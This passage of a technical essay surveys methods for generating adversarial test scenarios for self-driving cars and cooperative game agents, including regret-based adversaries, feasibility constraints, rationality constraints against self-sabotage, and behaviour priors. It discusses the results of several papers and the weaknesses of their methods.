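In PAIRED, a second agent, the antagonist, attempts the same maze. The adversary's reward is the antagonist's return minus the first agent's. If the goal is unreachable, both agents get zero return, so the adversary gets zero reward. To get a positive reward, the adversary has to build a maze that the antagonist solves and the first agent doesn't. If the agents also get a bonus for speed, the adversary gets the most reward from the easiest maze of this kind, because the antagonist finishes it fastest.

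Dennis and colleagues then tested their agents on mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40 per cent of attempts, against 10 per cent for agents trained with the minimising adversary and none for those trained on random layouts. In a second experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once it could use its full strength, the minimising adversary drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task possible.

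A tester can use the same arrangement but freeze the tested agent, so that only the adversary and the antagonist learn. In the crossing example, regret equals the avoidable part of each score, which is 0.39 for H, the pedestrian who hesitates, and 0.05 for R. An adversary that maximised regret would therefore select H.

This works only if the antagonist drives well. Suppose it comes from the same training process as the tested car, shares most of that car's fault, and hits hesitating pedestrians 38 per cent of the time. The measured regret for H then falls from 0.39 to 0.02. If the antagonist otherwise drives perfectly, R now has the highest regret, and the fault behind H no longer appears in the results. Nobody could use the adversary's reward alone to distinguish a fault that both agents share from a collision that no car could avoid.

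Luck can also distort the comparison. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues take the antagonist's best run in each maze and subtract the first agent's average. This is sensible in a fixed maze, where one success proves that a route exists, but in traffic one success may prove very little. Suppose the antagonist is the best possible car and gets ten runs against R, the pedestrian who runs out from behind a van. It hits him 90 per cent of the time, but has a 65 per cent chance of missing him at least once in the ten runs. The estimated regret for R is then 0.60 on average, against 0.40 for H, so the adversary would choose the nearly unavoidable collision. Comparing the two agents' averages would remove this error but add noise.

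Many later methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the learning agent's own record. One common estimate takes the agent's highest return so far in an environment and subtracts the return it predicts there. Another averages how much better things went than the agent had predicted. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked both on 2,500 layouts for a simulated robot that finds its way with a laser scanner. The first estimate rose slightly with the robot's success rate, although regret should fall as success rises. The second gave high scores to many layouts that the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect that the robot predicts its returns badly because it sees so little of its surroundings. A tester who ranked scenarios by such estimates could end up selecting ones that the tested agent handles well.

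Rutherford and colleagues also tried something close to true regret. In a solvable layout with no element of chance, the best agent always succeeds, so regret is 1 minus the robot's success rate. Robots trained on layouts chosen by this measure did about as well as those trained with the best method in the study, but only when the unsolvable layouts were removed beforehand. When they stayed in, the measure performed badly, because a layout that nobody can solve has a success rate of zero and so gets the highest possible regret score.

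That best method, which Rutherford and colleagues propose themselves, selects layouts by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. This favours tasks that the agent sometimes completes, which suits training. It would be a poor guide for testing, because a scenario in which a software fault makes the car hit a pedestrian every time would score zero.

### Looking for a way out of the collision

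A program can also search directly for a path that would have avoided a recorded collision. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) describes STRIVE, a system that does this in its second stage. STRIVE first takes eight-second clips of real traffic and alters the other vehicles' movements over the last six seconds until one of them collides with the tested car. It then keeps those movements fixed and searches for a path on which the tested car avoids a collision while still driving fairly ordinarily. If the search fails, STRIVE discards the scenario.

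One of the tested cars used a rule-based planner, the part of the driving software that decides where the car goes. STRIVE made this car collide in 27.4 per cent of the clips it altered, compared with 1.2 per cent of the unaltered versions, and found a way for the car to avoid 86.8 per cent of the collisions it caused. For a car that only replayed a recorded drive, it found a way to avoid 82.4 per cent. Collisions from behind were the type for which it most often found no solution, which Rempe and colleagues attribute to negligence by the following driver.

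STRIVE also searched for better planner settings, but most of the head-on and rear collisions still happened even with the best settings found for each scenario. A tester who used the best-tuned version of the same planner as the reference would have called these collisions unavoidable, although STRIVE had already found ways to avoid them. The planner kept failing because it could not change lanes.

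STRIVE's filter tests only whether escape was physically possible, and only approximately. A successful search doesn't show that a good driver would have escaped, because the search uses every other vehicle's future movements and keeps those vehicles on course when a driver intent on a collision would adjust. The search can also miss an escape, especially if the only way out involved very unusual driving.

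Filtering afterwards also wastes the effort that went into the discarded scenarios. *SaFeR*, by contrast, checks feasibility while the adversary is choosing its moves. Cui, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR*, use a quantity from control theory,

V(s) = min over π of max over t of h(s_t),

where s is the current situation and h is positive when the two vehicles are dangerously close and negative otherwise. V(s) describes the worst moment that lies ahead if the tested car drives as well as possible from now on. If it is zero or less, the car can still get away. The situations for which this holds make up the largest feasible region.

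Watching one driver shows only what that driver can escape, so it isn't enough to find this region. Cui and colleagues estimated V from 300,000 simulated encounters with two different driving programs, using a method that favours the best outcomes in the data. Twice a second, the adversary considers the 20 most probable moves under a model of ordinary traffic. It picks the one that brings it closest to the tested car while keeping that car in the region.

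The evaluation had two steps. First, the tested car replayed its recorded route without reacting, which gave the collision rate. Then a driving program called DiffusionPlanner took over the car, and the share of scenarios it got through was the solution rate. Adding the feasibility constraint lowered the collision rate only from 82.7 to 76.1 per cent, while it raised the solution rate from 52.7 to 86.5 per cent.

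Another generator in the comparison reached a collision rate of 91.5 per cent but a solution rate of only 32.4 per cent. Cui and colleagues conclude that most of its collisions were theoretically unavoidable, but the figures show only that DiffusionPlanner failed to avoid them. DiffusionPlanner had also driven the car in a third of the encounters used to estimate the region, so the constraint may partly reflect what that program can do.

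*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the vehicle's limits from the software's more explicitly. It aims for collisions that the vehicle could physically have avoided but its driving software does not. To judge what is physically avoidable, it takes the Mobileye distance formulas, removes the response time, and assumes that each vehicle brakes as hard as it can. It then adds the distance that the tested car could swerve in the time left. A separate network learns to predict how close the tested car is to a crash. While the tested car can still physically avoid a crash, the adversary is trained to increase the danger. When avoiding one becomes impossible, or is about to, the adversary is trained to make it possible again.

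On SafeBench, a set of eight traffic situations for testing driving software, three learned driving policies crashed in an average of 89.3 per cent of *ScenePilot*'s scenarios. The next best scenario generator achieved 83.1 per cent and produced more moments in which a crash was already physically inevitable. The measure of feasibility assumes a car that reacts instantly, so it can count a crash as avoidable when a car with a realistic delay could not avoid it. Each policy also received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its rate of turn, and whether there was a vehicle in front. Any policy limited to these inputs may be unable to avoid some collisions that the vehicle physically could.

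Ruan and colleagues retrained one of the policies on *ScenePilot*'s scenarios, with a separate copy for each traffic situation, and tested it on routes it had not seen. The policy kept the same four inputs, and its collision rate dropped from 85.4 to 7.2 per cent. Most of the original collisions were therefore avoidable in the sense of regret as well, at least for a policy that specialises in one kind of encounter.

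Other driving programs can serve as references too. Ruan and colleagues generated 100 left turns across oncoming traffic and tested seven programs on them. One of the learned policies crashed in 88 per cent of the cases, and the simulator's autopilot crashed in 11 per cent. If each program drove each case once, the autopilot avoided a collision in at least 77 of the cases where the learned policy crashed. This is direct evidence that better driving would have helped the learned policy. It is much weaker evidence about whether the autopilot's 11 collisions were avoidable, and a tester would need an even better driver to assess those.

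### What the law expects a driver to prevent

Regulators have also had to choose a standard of avoidability. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it as UN Regulation 185. A parallel UN Global Technical Regulation covers the same kind of system. The proposal for it, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and to document a safety case, a reasoned argument that the system can drive safely.

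*The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, describes the safety standard. In the conditions it was designed for, a driverless system must be at least as safe as a competent human driver, by preventing harm that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable".

"Preventable" is closer to regret than to fault. A car that breaks no traffic rule can still fail this standard if a competent driver, who corresponds to PAIRED's antagonist, would have avoided the crash. "Foreseeable" adds a condition that none of the three versions contains, because it concerns what a driver ought to expect from other people. A collision with a pedestrian who steps out while looking at a phone is foreseeable, and it is also preventable if the car has time to brake. A stationary car cannot prevent a pedestrian from walking into its side, however often this happens.

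A standard based on human ability also excludes failures that could be avoided only with faster than human reactions. Some of the collisions that Humeniuk and colleagues count as valid in their highway simulator are of this kind. A tester who kept only legally preventable failures would discard them, even though quick reactions are one of the main advantages that a machine should have.

The standard also needs numbers before a program can apply it. When the box falls 15 metres ahead, a driver who brakes within half a second stops in time, but one who takes a full second hits it. Whether that collision was preventable depends on which driver counts as competent.

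## Adversaries that act against their own interests

Even an avoidable collision may be one that no ordinary driver would cause. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained an adversary to make a simple rule-based agent fail and gave it no other reward. The tested agent takes the shortest path to a goal across a small arena and keeps its distance from any agent that comes close. It fails if it hits another agent or a wall. Over 1,000 test episodes, it failed 98.9 per cent of the time. The adversary itself failed 98.0 per cent of the time, because it deliberately collided with the tested agent. An engineer learns little from these failures, since an agent that aims at another will usually hit it.

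Lauffer and colleagues call such behaviour self-sabotage: an added objective leads an agent to act against its incentives in the underlying game. An adversary's interests are the rewards that the task itself would give it, such as points for a finished dish or a safe arrival. The tester separately scores the adversary on the other agent's failure. Ramming another car harms the adversary's interests but greatly raises this score, which is all that training responds to.

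Self-sabotage is the easiest solution for an adversary that shares a reward with the agent it is testing. The adversary only has to stop the task from getting done, and the same behaviour works with every partner, whereas exploiting a particular weakness requires learning what the tested agent does and which situations it handles badly. A new adversary acts at random and is already nearly useless as a partner, so it needs little training to learn sabotage. Once the shared reward is at its minimum, a more sophisticated attack can't improve the adversary's score.

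When interests only partly overlap, as in traffic, the adversary's score still leaves out its own losses. This is why the negated reward favoured a collision in the earlier example of two drivers at a junction.

### Giving the adversary something to lose

Wachi's remedy was to give each adversary a task of its own. It has a goal to reach, and it loses reward if it arrives late or hits anything. Its total reward is

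own reward + w × adversarial reward,

where w sets how much the tested agent's failure is worth to it.

This change alone made the attack almost ineffective. The tested agent's failure rate fell to 8.6 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent when the other agent had no adversarial reward. The adversary now had to cause a failure without getting hurt, and it could learn only from a 1 or a 0 at the end of each episode.

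Wachi therefore added three aids to learning and called the complete method FAILMAKER-ADVRL. One aid spreads the adversarial reward over the episode and gives most of it to the moments when the adversary is close to the tested agent.

Another method rewards only some of the adversaries when there are several. After a failure, the program re-runs the episode with one adversary at a time. If the tested agent fails again, that adversary could have caused the failure alone. The program then tests the remaining adversaries in pairs, then in larger groups up to a chosen size. Adversaries that don't reproduce the failure, either alone or in one of these groups, get no reward, so training doesn't reinforce the behaviour of a car that happened to be driving nearby.

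The third aid stores episodes with a failure separately from those without one and draws a fixed share of the training examples from each group, so that training regularly includes failures even when they are rare.

The table gives failure rates, in per cent, for tests with a single adversary.

| Adversary's reward and training | Arena: tested agent | Arena: adversary | Driving: tested car | Driving: adversary |
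|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 2.4 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 2.9 |
| Adversarial reward only | 98.9 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.0 |
| Both | 8.6 | 1.2 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Both, with reward spread by closeness | 60.8 | 1.2 | 42.3 | 1.8 |
| The same, plus identification of contributors | 79.6 | 1.0 | 65.6 | 2.0 |
| Complete method | 95.6 | 1.0 | 78.1 | 2.8 |

In the arena, the adversary trained with the complete method made the tested agent fail almost as often as the pure attacker did. In the driving simulator, its success rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the pure attacker's. In both settings, the adversary came to harm no more often than an agent with no hostile aim. Identifying contributors raised the failure rate from 60.8 to 79.6 per cent, which is puzzling because with a single adversary there is no other agent to rule out. Some of the differences between rows in the table may therefore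 come from chance variation between training runs.

The driving tests used a simulated two-lane coastal road, where the tested car failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The adversary earned its own reward by keeping to the middle of the road and driving fast. With two adversaries, the tested car failed in 84.5 per cent of episodes, while the adversaries failed in 3.2 and 3.4 per cent.

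In one recorded episode, the tested car hits a rock while the adversary touches nothing. The car's rules make it keep its distance from the nearest vehicle, so it probably moved away from the adversary without accounting for obstacles on its other side, a flaw that an engineer can fix.

A reward of this kind discourages self-sabotage but doesn't rule it out. In the junction example, a driver gets 1 point for crossing first and loses 100 in a collision. If the tester adds w points for a collision, ramming becomes the adversary's best choice again once w exceeds 101. The tester has to set w large enough to motivate an attack but small enough that the adversary's own losses still affect what it does.

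A low failure rate for the adversary is also only partial evidence that it behaves naturally, because a driver who forces others off the road but still arrives on time scores well on this measure.

### A best response to some partner

Lauffer and colleagues replace the adjustable price with a constraint. The adversary may minimise the tested agent's reward only with a policy that would be the best possible choice for somebody playing alongside some partner. In symbols, with π for the tested agent's policy and α for the adversary's, the problem is

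min over α of U(π, α), subject to: α is a best response to at least one partner policy π′.

Here, a best response to a partner π′ is a policy that maximises the adversary's own reward with that partner. π′ can be hypothetical and does not have to resemble the tested agent.

Lauffer and colleagues illustrate the idea with a game in which both players choose one action and receive the same reward:

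| | Adversary plays C | Adversary plays D | Adversary plays E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested agent plays A | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Tested agent plays B | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An unconstrained adversary plays E, which gives both players −1 whatever the tested agent does, so the result contains no information about that agent.

The constraint rules out E, because C or D would be better with any partner. It allows C, which is a best response to a partner who plays A, and D, which is a best response to a partner who plays B. If the tested agent always plays A, the constrained adversary therefore plays D and the reward is 0. This failure is informative, because the tested agent would have scored 1 by playing B.

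Suppose the tested agent can now learn, and plays A with probability p. It gets p on average against C and 1 − p against D. The lower of these averages is highest at p = 0.5, where the tested agent averages 0.5 against any rational partner. In this game, training with the constraint produces an agent that can handle both conventions, while against the unconstrained adversary it has nothing to learn.

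In a game with thousands of states, nobody can list the policies that are best responses to something. Lauffer and colleagues get round this by splitting the adversary's job between two agents. The adversary itself trains only to earn as much of its own reward as it can, in a separate copy of the game, with a partner called the manipulator. It gets no reward for the tested agent's failure. The manipulator does, but it never meets the tested agent and can affect the result only through what the adversary learns from playing with it. Each round of training goes as follows:

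1. The adversary plays with the manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a higher reward for itself.
2. The updated adversary plays with the tested agent.
3. The program calculates how a small change in the manipulator's behaviour would have altered the adversary's learning, and through it the tested agent's result. It then adjusts the manipulator in the direction that lowers that result.

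In the small game, if the tested agent plays A, the manipulator learns to play B. The adversary learns to play D because D works well with B, and D happens to work badly with A. After training, the researchers discard the manipulator and keep the adversary.

The method is called rational policy gradient. A manipulator could also lower the score by leaving the adversary with no experience of the situations that the tested agent creates. An adversary that fails because those situations are unfamiliar is no more informative than one that sabotages. To prevent this, the method has the adversary spend a small part of its training cooperating with the tested agent. If that part is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

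### Separating robust agents from fragile ones

Lauffer and colleagues tried the method in a game where two agents collect red or green coins on a grid and then meet. Each reveals one of its coins at random, and both get 1 point if the colours match. The agents could not see each other's positions, so neither could react to what the other did.

An unconstrained adversary reduced every tested agent's reward to zero by collecting no coins, including agents that had scored 0.98 in training. A tester with only these results would have to rank all the agents equal.

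One version of the constrained attack minimised the tested agent's reward. The other maximised a form of regret by comparing the tested agent with a second agent, as PAIRED does.

| How the tested agent was trained | Reward in training | Unconstrained attack | Constrained, lowest reward | Constrained, highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against a constrained regret-maximising adversary | 0.93 | 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
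| Against a constrained reward-minimising adversary | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| In a varied population, with the constraint | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| With copies of itself | 0.98 | 0.0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |

In the last column, the two agents that had trained against constrained adversaries kept most of their reward, while the two with the best training scores lost most of theirs.

The column before it suggests that the search can miss strong adversaries. An adversary that holds the self-trained agent to 0.16 evidently exists, so a search for the lowest reward under the same constraint should have done at least as well, but the adversary it found left the agent at 0.96. Lauffer and colleagues report that this version finds weaknesses inconsistently. A high score under a constrained attack may therefore mean only that training failed to find the partner that would have exposed the agent.

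Unconstrained adversaries were even worse as training partners. An agent trained against one scored 0.0 in training and in every test, because it never had a partner it could earn anything with.

The clearest example comes from Overcooked, a cooperative kitchen game. Lauffer and colleagues trained an agent with copies of itself in a small kitchen, where it earned 240 points with its usual partner. Their project page shows an unconstrained adversary standing in front of the plate dispenser so that no dish can leave the kitchen. The constrained adversary instead walks anticlockwise round the kitchen. The tested agent had only ever met partners who moved clockwise, so the two cooks block each other's way and the reward drops to 4.6. Walking anticlockwise works well with a partner who does the same, and a person might easily do it.

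The constraint also helps show that a failure was avoidable. If the adversary and its hypothetical partner π′ earn a high shared reward together, the tested agent could have earned that reward by behaving as π′ does. The anticlockwise cook therefore exposes a failure that a more flexible agent would have avoided. But this inference fails if π′ itself plays very badly.

### What the constraint lets through

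Requiring an adversary to be rational with some partner is a weak constraint, because the tester can choose a partner so bad that almost any policy is rational. In the coin game, if one agent collects no coins, the reward is zero whatever the other does. Every policy is therefore a best response to that agent, including collecting no coins, which is the sabotage the constraint should exclude.

In practice, Lauffer and colleagues' adversaries did not act against their own interests, probably because a manipulator that never scores gives the adversary nothing to learn from, while the part of its training spent with the tested agent rewards cooperation. This result depends on the training procedure, though, and Lauffer and colleagues say they have no formal guarantee that the procedure converges to rational strategies.

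The constraint also permits crashes, as in chicken, one of Lauffer and colleagues' examples. In this game, each of two players either yields or goes ahead. If both yield, each gets 0. If only one yields, that player gets −1 and the other gets 1. If both go ahead, they crash and each gets −10. An adversary that always goes ahead is rational, because this is the best response to a partner who yields, but it causes a crash when the tested agent also goes ahead. Adversaries trained with and without the constraint play identically in this game.

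Such a crash may still be worth recording, because drivers sometimes go ahead believing the other car will stop. An adversary whose behaviour is rational with some possible partner can still guess wrong about the partner it actually has. A stricter rule could require the adversary to be a best response to the tested agent itself, but in a game with shared rewards this would allow only ideal partners, which would no longer be adversaries.

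In a zero-sum game, a rationality constraint changes nothing, because the adversary is already playing to win, which makes it a best response to the tested agent. This lack of effect, sometimes raised as an objection to the method, follows from the definition of self-sabotage, which cannot occur when one side's loss is the other's gain. Other artefacts can still occur in these games, and the constraint does not help testers of Go programs or simulated wrestlers guard against them.

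### Sabotage behind a handshake

Self-sabotage also appears when researchers try to produce a variety of agents. Adversarial diversity, the method mentioned earlier, trains agents to do well with copies of themselves and badly with one another.

The agents can satisfy that objective without finding different ways of doing the task. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method as a handshake. An agent opens with an arbitrary sequence of moves, and a copy of itself replies correctly. If the reply is wrong, the agent treats its partner as a stranger and ruins the task.

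CoMeDi, a later method for producing varied partners, is designed to make strangers harder to recognise. For part of each training episode, the agent's partner switches at random between the moves of a familiar partner and those of a stranger. The agent then finishes the task with the familiar partner, so sabotaging whenever the play looks strange sometimes hurts its own results.

Lauffer and colleagues give a one-move game in which CoMeDi cannot work. One pair of players chooses A and C, another chooses B and E, and each pair scores 1. If the second player of the first pair switches from C to D, its own pair's score drops from 1 to 0.9, but its score with a stranger who plays B drops from 0 to −1. D is worse than C with every partner, yet the diversity objective favours it. Because the game ends after one move, players see no unfamiliar behaviour to recognise, and there is nothing for CoMeDi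 to disguise.

In the small Overcooked kitchen, agents trained for adversarial diversity scored 240 with themselves and 1.25 with each other. Agents trained with CoMeDi scored 220 and 2. The recordings show agents standing in front of the plate dispenser, not the incompatible styles of cooking that the scores might suggest. With the rationality constraint added, agents trained for diversity scored 240 both with themselves and with each other.

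Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen offers very little real diversity and that scores between agents fall only if something rewards sabotage. But their own anticlockwise cook reduced a partner's reward to 4.6 in the same kitchen without sabotage, which seems to conflict with that conclusion. A plausible explanation is that agents trained together in a varied group learned to step aside for each other, while the agent trained only with copies of itself did not.

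### Competent only where somebody checks

Rewarding an adversary for regret removes its incentive to build a maze with no way out, but Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025) show in *ROTATE* that it doesn't remove the incentive to be a useless partner. ROTATE trains an agent to cooperate with strangers by alternating between two phases. First a teammate learns to maximise the agent's regret, then the agent learns to work with all the teammates produced so far.

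Wang and colleagues' counterexample has two actions for each player and a shared reward:

| | Teammate plays X | Teammate plays Y |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays A | 5 | 1 |
| Agent plays B | 5 | 0 |

Suppose the agent always plays B. If the teammate plays X, the agent gets 5, which is the most anyone could get, so its regret is 0. If the teammate plays Y, the agent gets 0 when it could have had 1, so its regret is 1. A teammate that maximises regret will play Y, even though this gives up at least 4 of the 5 points available. The rationality constraint would exclude Y, since X is better with every partner.

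Wang and colleagues use a different safeguard. They reward the teammate for being good with somebody:

teammate's score = regret + λ × return with its best possible partner.

In the example, X now scores 0 + 5λ and Y scores 1 + λ. The teammate prefers X once λ is greater than 0.25. They also prove a general guarantee. If R_max is the highest return that any teammate can achieve with its best partner, and R_min the lowest return that any teammate can inflict on the agent, then a teammate that maximises this score achieves at least

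(λ · R_max + R_min) / (λ + 1)

with its best partner. Here R_max is 5 and R_min is 0, so λ = 1 guarantees at least 2.5. Y can earn no more than 1 with anyone, which rules it out.

This guarantee covers competence only from the start of an episode and with the best partner present. A teammate can meet it by behaving perfectly in every situation that this partner brings about, and still behave terribly in all others.

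Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot chef in a narrow kitchen. It cooks well, but if anyone comes too close, it makes a safety stop and blocks the corridor for the rest of the episode. Its best partner keeps clear and never triggers the stop, so the robot passes the competence check. The agent under training comes too close, after which no partner could finish a dish. The stop increases regret without affecting the robot's result in the check.

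The robot also satisfies Lauffer and colleagues' constraint, because it is a best response to the partner who keeps clear. Its behaviour in situations that never arise with that partner doesn't affect this. Wang and colleagues point out that neither condition implies the other, since a competent teammate need not be a best response to any partner.

ROTATE closes the gap by also testing the teammate's competence in situations that arose while it was playing with the agent. It replaces the agent with the teammate's best partner and rewards the teammate for doing well from there. It also makes the reverse swap, measuring regret from situations that arose with the best partner. This makes a handshake useless, because the teammate can no longer tell from a correct opening who will play the rest of the episode.

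Wang and colleagues built a five-round game in which either player can choose a sabotage action that takes a point from both players and ends the game. Teammates trained on regret from the start of the game chose sabotage with near certainty in more than a third of the 341 possible situations. Adding the competence term reduced sabotage, but its average probability was still 0.21 when the term's weight, λ, was 5, the highest they tried. When they checked competence in the situations that arose with the agent, a λ of 3 was enough to bring that probability to zero.

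The difference mattered less in the kitchen tasks. Adding the simpler competence term narrowed the gap to ROTATE on four of the six standard tasks, and Wang and colleagues accept that it is enough to reduce sabotage there. CoMeDi's agents stood in front of the plate dispenser in Lauffer and colleagues' recordings, but CoMeDi produced the second-best results on four of the six tasks. A set of training partners can evidently be useful even if it includes some sabotage. Sabotage is a bigger problem in testing, because every sabotaged episode counts as a failure of the tested agent.

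### Choosing among partners that a model has learned

Chaudhary and colleagues prevent the adversary from controlling individual moves. They first train a generative model on 100,000 recorded games between simulated agents that cooperate well. The model turns a list of 16 numbers into a complete way of playing, and similar lists give similar partners. They then freeze the model and let the adversary choose only the 16 numbers. Their system, GOAT, trains a cooperative agent against these partners, but the same search would also work for testing an agent whose training has stopped.

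An adversary that cannot change the model cannot make it perform handshakes or block the plate dispenser unless the recordings already contained such behaviour. But the model can still produce poor partners, and whether the adversary looks for them depends on the score. Chaudhary and colleagues compared two scores in an Overcooked kitchen where cooks can make soup from onions or tomatoes. The adversary that minimised reward settled in one region of the model, where one of the partners it found stood still in a corner.

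GOAT estimates regret as the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. Two cooks who both stand in a corner earn nothing, so the idle partner has zero regret. The adversary that maximised regret moved from region to region as the agent learned to handle each kind of partner. Agents trained with it did better with a model of human play that neither had seen in training. However, the estimate can undervalue useful partners. A specialist who only chops onions may earn nothing with another onion chopper and still be an excellent partner for somebody else.

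Chaudhary and colleagues also had 40 people play with the resulting agents. In the kitchen with two ingredients, GOAT's agent scored 38 per cent higher than the previous best method. In a simpler kitchen the difference was not statistically significant, which they attribute to both methods scoring close to the maximum. The partners that a tester can find this way depend entirely on the recordings. If no recorded agent ever walks anticlockwise, the adversary may never find the partner who exposes the clockwise cook. Models learned from human driving limit adversaries in traffic in a similar way.

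### Partners who really are careless or hostile

Every restriction so far assumes that the other party is reasonably sensible, but people often aren't. Some cooks stand in the way, and some drivers look at their phones. A tester who excludes all such behaviour may release an agent that works only with sensible partners.

Removing incompetent teammates can hide a real fault, as the small game with X and Y shows. A teammate who plays Y is incompetent, so ROTATE's competence term removes it. But with that teammate, an agent scores 0 by playing B and would score 1 by playing A. With a competent teammate, who plays X, A scores no lower than B. B is therefore the worse choice, but tests that use only teammates who play X will not reveal this.

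Whether a bad partner makes a useful test depends on how much the tested agent can do despite it. Wang and colleagues compared ROTATE with an adversary that only minimised reward. They used each to train agents, then paired those agents with new partners. In one Overcooked kitchen, each cook has everything needed to work alone, so a hostile partner can't stop the other from cooking. The agent trained against the minimising adversary did best there, with 258.6 points to ROTATE's 251.7. In a kitchen where neither cook can finish a dish without the other, the agent trained against the minimising adversary scored 36.3 to ROTATE's 107.0. In a cooperative apple-gathering game, it collected 19 per cent of the apples, while ROTATE's agent collected 89.5 per cent.

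A tester who expects careless partners can therefore include them, as long as regret or some other check removes the failures that the agent could not have avoided. It makes sense to report failures with careless partners separately from failures with competent ones, because the repairs are likely to differ. An agent that cannot cope with cooks who move anticlockwise needs to learn another convention, while one that waits for ever behind an idle cook needs to notice that the cook will not help.

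A further difficulty is that hostile people usually have interests too. A driver might brake hard to be hit from behind and claim the insurance money. An adversary with an ordinary driver's rewards gains nothing by imitating him, and the rationality constraint may exclude his behaviour because it doesn't account for the insurance payout. To test a car against such a driver, the tester has to include the payout in the adversary's own reward.

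## Failures that would almost never happen

An adversary may have sensible interests and still rely on behaviour that a car will hardly ever encounter. Few drivers, for example, stage crashes for insurance money, even though it can be profitable. Engineers who cannot repair everything at once need to know how likely each failure is. Papers usually discuss this as realism, a word they use for three different properties.

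### Possible, familiar and frequent

A scenario can be physically possible, in that people and vehicles could move that way, and still almost never happen. A pedestrian can't jump six metres sideways from a standstill. Crossing the road backwards is possible, but it resembles almost nothing in recordings of traffic. Ordinary actions can also combine into a rare event. If two drivers move into the same gap from opposite sides at the same instant, each makes an ordinary lane change, but the coincidence hardly ever happens.

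Programs check whether a drive is physically possible by using a map and limits on acceleration and steering, so they accept anything a stunt driver could do. They check whether generated drives resemble real ones by comparing them with recorded drives, and the result depends heavily on what they compare. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* reports several measures for its generator, SAGE, and for older ones such as CAT. Some are penalties for individual drives. Another, the Wasserstein distance, compares whole collections of drives. It is roughly the average amount by which the values in one collection must shift to match those in the other. Lower is better in every column except the success rate.

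| Generator | Successful attacks | Penalty for odd behaviour | Penalty for odd vehicle motion | Penalty for crossing lines | Distance from recorded accelerations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 94.9% | 8.94 | 3.14 | 9.08 | 1.56 |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 0 | 16.3% | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.95 | 1.46 |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 0.5 | 50.4% | 0.48 | 2.06 | 0.95 | 1.52 |
| SAGE, adversarial weight 1 | 76.2% | 1.43 | 2.48 | 1.08 | 2.10 |

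CAT's accelerations are closer to recorded traffic than those of SAGE at full strength, although CAT's penalty for odd behaviour is six times as high. This is possible because the last column doesn't account for when each acceleration happened, so a set of drives can have the right mix of braking and speeding up but at the wrong moments. The paper suggests that SAGE's larger distance comes from coherent but rare manoeuvres, which is plausible, but silly manoeuvres could also produce it.

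None of these columns gives a frequency. Finding out how many pedestrians hesitate per million crossings requires watching many crossings, or building a traffic model from the observations of people who have.

### Charging the adversary for unusual behaviour

A common remedy is to pay the adversary for failures and charge it for behaving unlike people. The charge needs a behaviour prior, a model of how people normally act, usually learned from recordings. Write α for the adversary's policy and α₀ for the prior. The adversary then maximises

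expected score − β · D(α ‖ α₀),

where β sets the price of unusual behaviour and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q,

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) · log(P(x) / Q(x)), summed over every possible behaviour x.

The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical, and grows as P puts more probability on things that are rare under Q. If one pedestrian in a thousand hesitates and the adversary always does, the divergence is log 1,000, or about 6.9. If the adversary does something that has zero probability under the prior, the divergence is infinite. Adaptive stress testing had already penalised its adversary for unlikely actions, but measured how unlikely they were against simple averages instead of a learned model of behaviour.

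Hao, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, learned their prior from recorded traffic on an American highway and at junctions. They used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains one network to drive until a second, trained to tell its driving from the recordings, can no longer do so. The adversary then received a reward for closing in on the tested car, 1 for hitting it and −1 for hitting anyone else. At every step it also received up to 0.02 for natural driving, with the full amount for matching the prior and nothing once its divergence from the prior reached 25.

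They compared this adversary with one that had no reward for natural driving, using 2,000 rounds of simulation:

| | Collisions with tested car | Collisions with others | Acceleration (m/s²) | Steering (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulated traffic | – | – | −3.09 to 2.08 | −0.73 to 0.72 |
| Adversary without the prior | 62.8% | 9.1% | −6.69 to 10.58 | −3.38 to 3.15 |
| Adversary with the prior | 42.2% | 5.8% | −4.94 to 6.25 | −1.64 to 1.58 |

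With the prior, the adversary caused about a third fewer collisions and no longer drove in the wildest ways. When Hao and colleagues sorted the collisions by type, the strangest types, such as two cars meeting rear to rear, had disappeared. But the guided adversary still accelerated up to three times as hard as ordinary traffic, and its steering figure of 1.64 radians is 94 degrees. If that is the angle of the front wheels, as is usual in such simulators, no ordinary car could turn them that far. The paper's "44% efficiency gain" is an increase in a weighted sum of the rewards for attack and for natural driving, not in the speed of testing. At the junctions, the same sum rose by only 1 per cent.

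The size of the rewards probably explains much of this. One collision earns the adversary as much as fifty steps of perfectly natural driving, and once its divergence exceeds 25, it can behave even more strangely without any further penalty.

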